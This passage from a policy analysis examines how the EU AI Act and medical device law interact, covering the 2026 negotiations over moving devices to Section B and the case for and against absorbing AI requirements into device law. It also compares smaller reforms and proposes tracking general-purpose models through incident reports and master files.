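Less than four weeks later, the Commission published a different idea in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would revise device law. The proposal's fourth article, as reproduced by CPME (2026), an association of European doctors, would move medical devices and laboratory tests from Section A of the AI Act's product list to Section B. The Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A, but apply to those in Section B only through the products' own laws. St John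 Lynch, Loughran and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices*, call the move central to the proposal's reforms for AI devices.

The European Parliament went further. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) criticises a committee text that would have deleted Section A, and Medical Device Network reports that the Parliament voted on 26 March 2026 to put devices in Section B. The Commission would have had to write AI requirements into each of the twelve laws then in Section A, for products as different as toys and gas boilers.

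The member states refused, and in a note of 17 April the Council of the EU (2026) recorded "no support in the Council" for such a radical change. It expected the sectors concerned to be largely exempt from the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future, with different rules and authorities in each. The Council instead offered the Parliament a package of five smaller changes.

Both sides needed to settle quickly because the high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Finland had already warned, in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), that adding new issues would push adoption closer to that date. Denmark wanted extending the deadlines to remain the main aim. MedTech Europe (2026) reports that a negotiating session failed on 28 April and that the next one, on 6 May, produced a deal. The European Union published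 the final law on 24 July, nine days before the original start date.

Under that law, machinery moved to Section B and devices stayed in Section A. MedTech Europe attributes the exemption for industrial AI to sustained pressure from Germany. There are also reasonable legal grounds for treating the two differently, because machinery law already includes machine learning in its list of safety components that need an outside assessment, whereas device law doesn't explicitly address the risks of AI. The Commission therefore has less to add to machinery law. The risks differ too, since the main risk from a robot arm is injury, while a triage ranking can also discriminate. But the main risk from lifts is also injury, and they stayed in Section A, so lobbying probably explains more of the result than principle does.

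Machinery is now a useful test of one regime absorbing another, though it is not yet clear whether the Commission will have the new requirements ready for August 2028.

### The argument for a single device pathway

A company that makes AI software for detecting cancer in tissue samples must already prove clinical validity and monitor safety throughout the product's life. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues that a separate AI procedure would repeat that work "without adding a single meaningful patient safety check". The association also argues that one assessor should judge the whole of a continuous glucose monitor, because the risk to the patient is inseparable from the device. If the monitor shows the wrong sugar level, a patient may inject the wrong dose of insulin, whether the error began in the sensor or the algorithm.

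That is a good argument against separate assessments, but the AI Act already merges them for Section A products. The AI requirements probably also add a safety check, since the Act explicitly requires the manufacturer to look for groups of patients in whom the software misses more tumours.

The industry has a stronger argument about capacity. The European Commission counts 51 notified bodies authorised under device law and 19 under the law on laboratory tests. If a small manufacturer's notified body decides that the extra authorisation it needs under the AI Act isn't worth the effort, the manufacturer has to find another one, even though its device hasn't changed. Absorption would avoid this. Someone would still have to check that the notified bodies understand AI, but Osborne Clarke expects the joint teams proposed for assessing them under the revised device law to include AI experts.

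MedTech Europe (2026) also warns that companies are moving investment away from Europe and that patients face disruption to the technologies they depend on. These complaints are about device law. The European Commission's evaluation found that device law had improved safety at "high and often disproportionate compliance costs". It seems odd to move AI requirements into a regime that the industry describes as failing, although MedTech Europe could reply that the revision is meant to repair that regime at the same time.

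### The argument against leaving the AI Act

The TÜV association (TÜV-Verband) represents Germany's technical testing companies, some of which act as notified bodies. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (September 2026), it warned that devices could leave the AI Act alongside the device reform. Health Action International, a non-profit organisation that worked on its paper with the legal scholar Hannah van Kolfschooten, argues that AI devices would still be labelled "high-risk" but would have no meaningful high-risk obligations. It doesn't consider "mirroring", or copying the AI Act's requirements into device law, an adequate substitute.

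Mirroring can leave a gap. If devices leave Section A on one date and the copied requirements start two years later, nobody has to meet the AI requirements in between. The two versions can also diverge, since legislators might update the rules on training data in the AI Act and forget the version in device law.

CPME objects on more practical grounds, pointing out that Article 8(2) of the AI Act already lets manufacturers merge their testing and documentation, and that guidance on the two laws exists. It would prefer more guidance to another change in the framework. The triage company might well agree, since it has to design for a start date in December 2027 or August 2028 without knowing which law will contain the requirements.

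Sebastian Fischer of TÜV SÜD, a large German testing company, was less pessimistic about the Commission's proposal. He told RAPS that device law would take precedence and that the AI requirements would effectively move into its first annex, which contains the general safety requirements. Osborne Clarke's analysis partly supports him, since device law and the draft amendments contain some obligations on transparency, human oversight, robustness, data governance and quality management. But on security, the firm finds only that the proposed text "implicitly" addresses some of the AI Act's concerns, and manufacturers under commercial pressure may not meet requirements that are only implied.

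The testing companies earn money from assessments, which is a reason to discount their warnings somewhat. But an exit would put only the AI part of that work at risk, because devices in class IIa and above would still need a notified body under the present rules. The doctors and Health Action International, who don't sell assessments, reached the same conclusion as the testing companies.

Much of this disagreement would disappear if legislators wrote the full requirements into device law and brought them into force on the day the AI Act's version stopped applying. MedTech Europe says it wants the same level of safety, so it would have little reason to object. A proposal that removes the existing duties before replacing them deserves much more suspicion.

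### Where the device revision stands

When health ministers discussed the revision in June 2026, one of the unresolved points was how to adapt the rules to AI devices, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council continues work on simplifying rules on medical devices*. Parliament's public health committee has since approved the revision, largely keeping the Commission's proposal but adding some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On 8 December the Council adopted its general approach, the position it will take into negotiations.

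The TÜV association (TÜV-Verband) responded the same day in *Medizinprodukte*. It welcomed progress on the reform but warned that the Council's position would mean fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. It wants less testing and lower fees for manufacturers with a proven record of quality, instead of lower requirements for everyone.

If the association is right about the AI requirements, health ministers accepted in December at least part of what the Council rejected in April. This may be because a different group of officials, responsible for simplification laws, had negotiated the AI amendments. But weaker requirements could also come from a narrower exemption or a longer delay instead of a move to Section B. The committee's position is also uncertain, because the move takes up a single article of a long proposal and the committee could have dropped it while keeping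 most of the rest. The committee more likely kept it, since the Parliament as a whole voted for the same move in March.

The Parliament and the Council have not yet agreed on a common text, so devices remain in Section A.

### An exit with a catch for the triage system

The triage system would be an awkward case under absorption because it is high-risk on two grounds, as a medical device and as a use listed in Annex III. Article 2(2) of the AI Act, which exempts Section B products from most of the Act, covers systems classified as high-risk under Article 6(1), the product route. It doesn't mention systems that are also high-risk under Annex III.

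On a broad reading, the triage system would leave the AI Act's high-risk regime entirely. The company would lose its Article 4a permission to use data on ethnic origin to test for bias, unless device law or another law replaced it. The hospital group would no longer have oversight and logging duties for the system, as is the case for the pharmacy robot. A patient whom the software had ranked too low would lose the right under Article 86 to have the hospital explain the system's role in the decision. The hospital group's duties and the patient's right would be the hardest to replace, because device law mostly regulates manufacturers.

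On a narrow reading, the triage system would stay high-risk under Annex III, and a reform meant to end duplicate procedures would create one. Once devices left Section A, the rule that merges the two assessments would no longer cover them, so a notified body would assess the software under device law and the company would separately assess it under the AI Act. The cancer detection software, which isn't in Annex III, would leave Section A without this problem.

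The broad reading better fits the word "only" in Article 2(2). The narrow reading also has some support, because legislators deliberately listed emergency triage in Annex III and much triage software is a medical device. One sentence in the revised law could settle which reading applies.

### What the smaller reforms would change

Absorption is the most drastic option. Others would leave both laws in place and cut the work of complying with them.

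| Reform | What would change for the triage system | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption into device law | The company would take its AI requirements from device law | Device law, the model duties and, on the narrow reading, a separate AI Act assessment |
| Limits where device law is equivalent, under Article 2(13) | The company could probably drop some duties on quality management and documentation | Data governance, human oversight and the hospital group's duties |
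| Deemed compliance for security | Proof of security under device law would also count under the AI Act | Tests of accuracy, robustness and bias |
| A lead authority | The company would have one place to ask questions and file reports | All the duties |
| Joint standards | One set of tests and documents could show compliance with both laws | All the duties |

The limits are the only smaller reform with a firm date, since the Commission must specify them by 2 August 2027. But its power to do so covers only Section A products. If devices move to Section B a few months later, the Commission's work will be wasted. If it waits to see whether they do, manufacturers will get no relief before the first high-risk duties start.

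Deemed compliance would work well for security, where the triage system can't use the AI Act's existing shortcut. The device revision would strengthen device law's security requirements, so legislators could treat a device that meets them as secure under the AI Act too. A general rule like South Korea's would be riskier, because it could remove the only explicit duty to check for bias.

Establishing a lead authority would require little change, since the device authority already supervises the triage system under both laws. The missing parts are a right to a binding answer within a fixed time, which American manufacturers of combination products already have, and a duty on the authority to pass incident reports to the AI Office. Adding these would save the company some correspondence and much uncertainty, but not much testing.

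Joint standards seem the safest choice because they would be useful whether or not one regime absorbs the others. A standard for showing that training data represent a hospital's patients can support the same requirement in either the AI Act or device law. The industry and the testing companies could both accept joint standards. The drawback is that they would probably take a long time to produce, given how late the AI Act's own standards are.

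### Reaching the model

Absorption, limits, deemed compliance, a lead authority and joint standards for devices all concern the triage system as a product. None of them affects the company's duties as the provider of a general-purpose model.

That is mostly as it should be, since device law contains nothing that could replace those duties. But the people who assess devices and the people who assess models don't see each other's evidence. In the earlier example of forty device makers with the same faulty model, no authority was sure to combine the figures that would have revealed the fault.

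A modest remedy would be to require device makers to state the model and its version when they register a device and whenever they report an incident. The EU already has a medical device database, Eudamed, and the device revision would give the European Medicines Agency a supporting role when national authorities follow up incidents. With this information, the agency could sort the reports by model and ask why one model appeared in so many. The reports would include only the misses that somebody had noticed and reported, so they would give a weaker signal than a full count. Legislators could add this requirement to the revision they are negotiating now, whether or not devices stay in Section A.

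Drug law offers a model for handling the evidence required before sale. A company that makes an active ingredient for several drug makers can file its confidential manufacturing details directly with the medicines authority in a master file. Each drug maker refers to the file and receives only the part it needs. An AI developer could likewise file its version history, known failures and test results on emergency calls with the AI Office. The notified bodies for all forty device makers could then refer to one file, and a small device maker wouldn't have to bargain with a large developer for information the developer would rather keep secret.

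The AI Office would need doctors to judge the file and a legal basis for sharing it with notified bodies. Device law's expert panels already give opinions on clinical evidence, and the European Commission's proposal would widen their expertise and advisory role, so the AI Office could perhaps use them.

An error in a master file could also affect all forty reviews, so each device maker would still have to test its own product on real calls, including calls from older patients.
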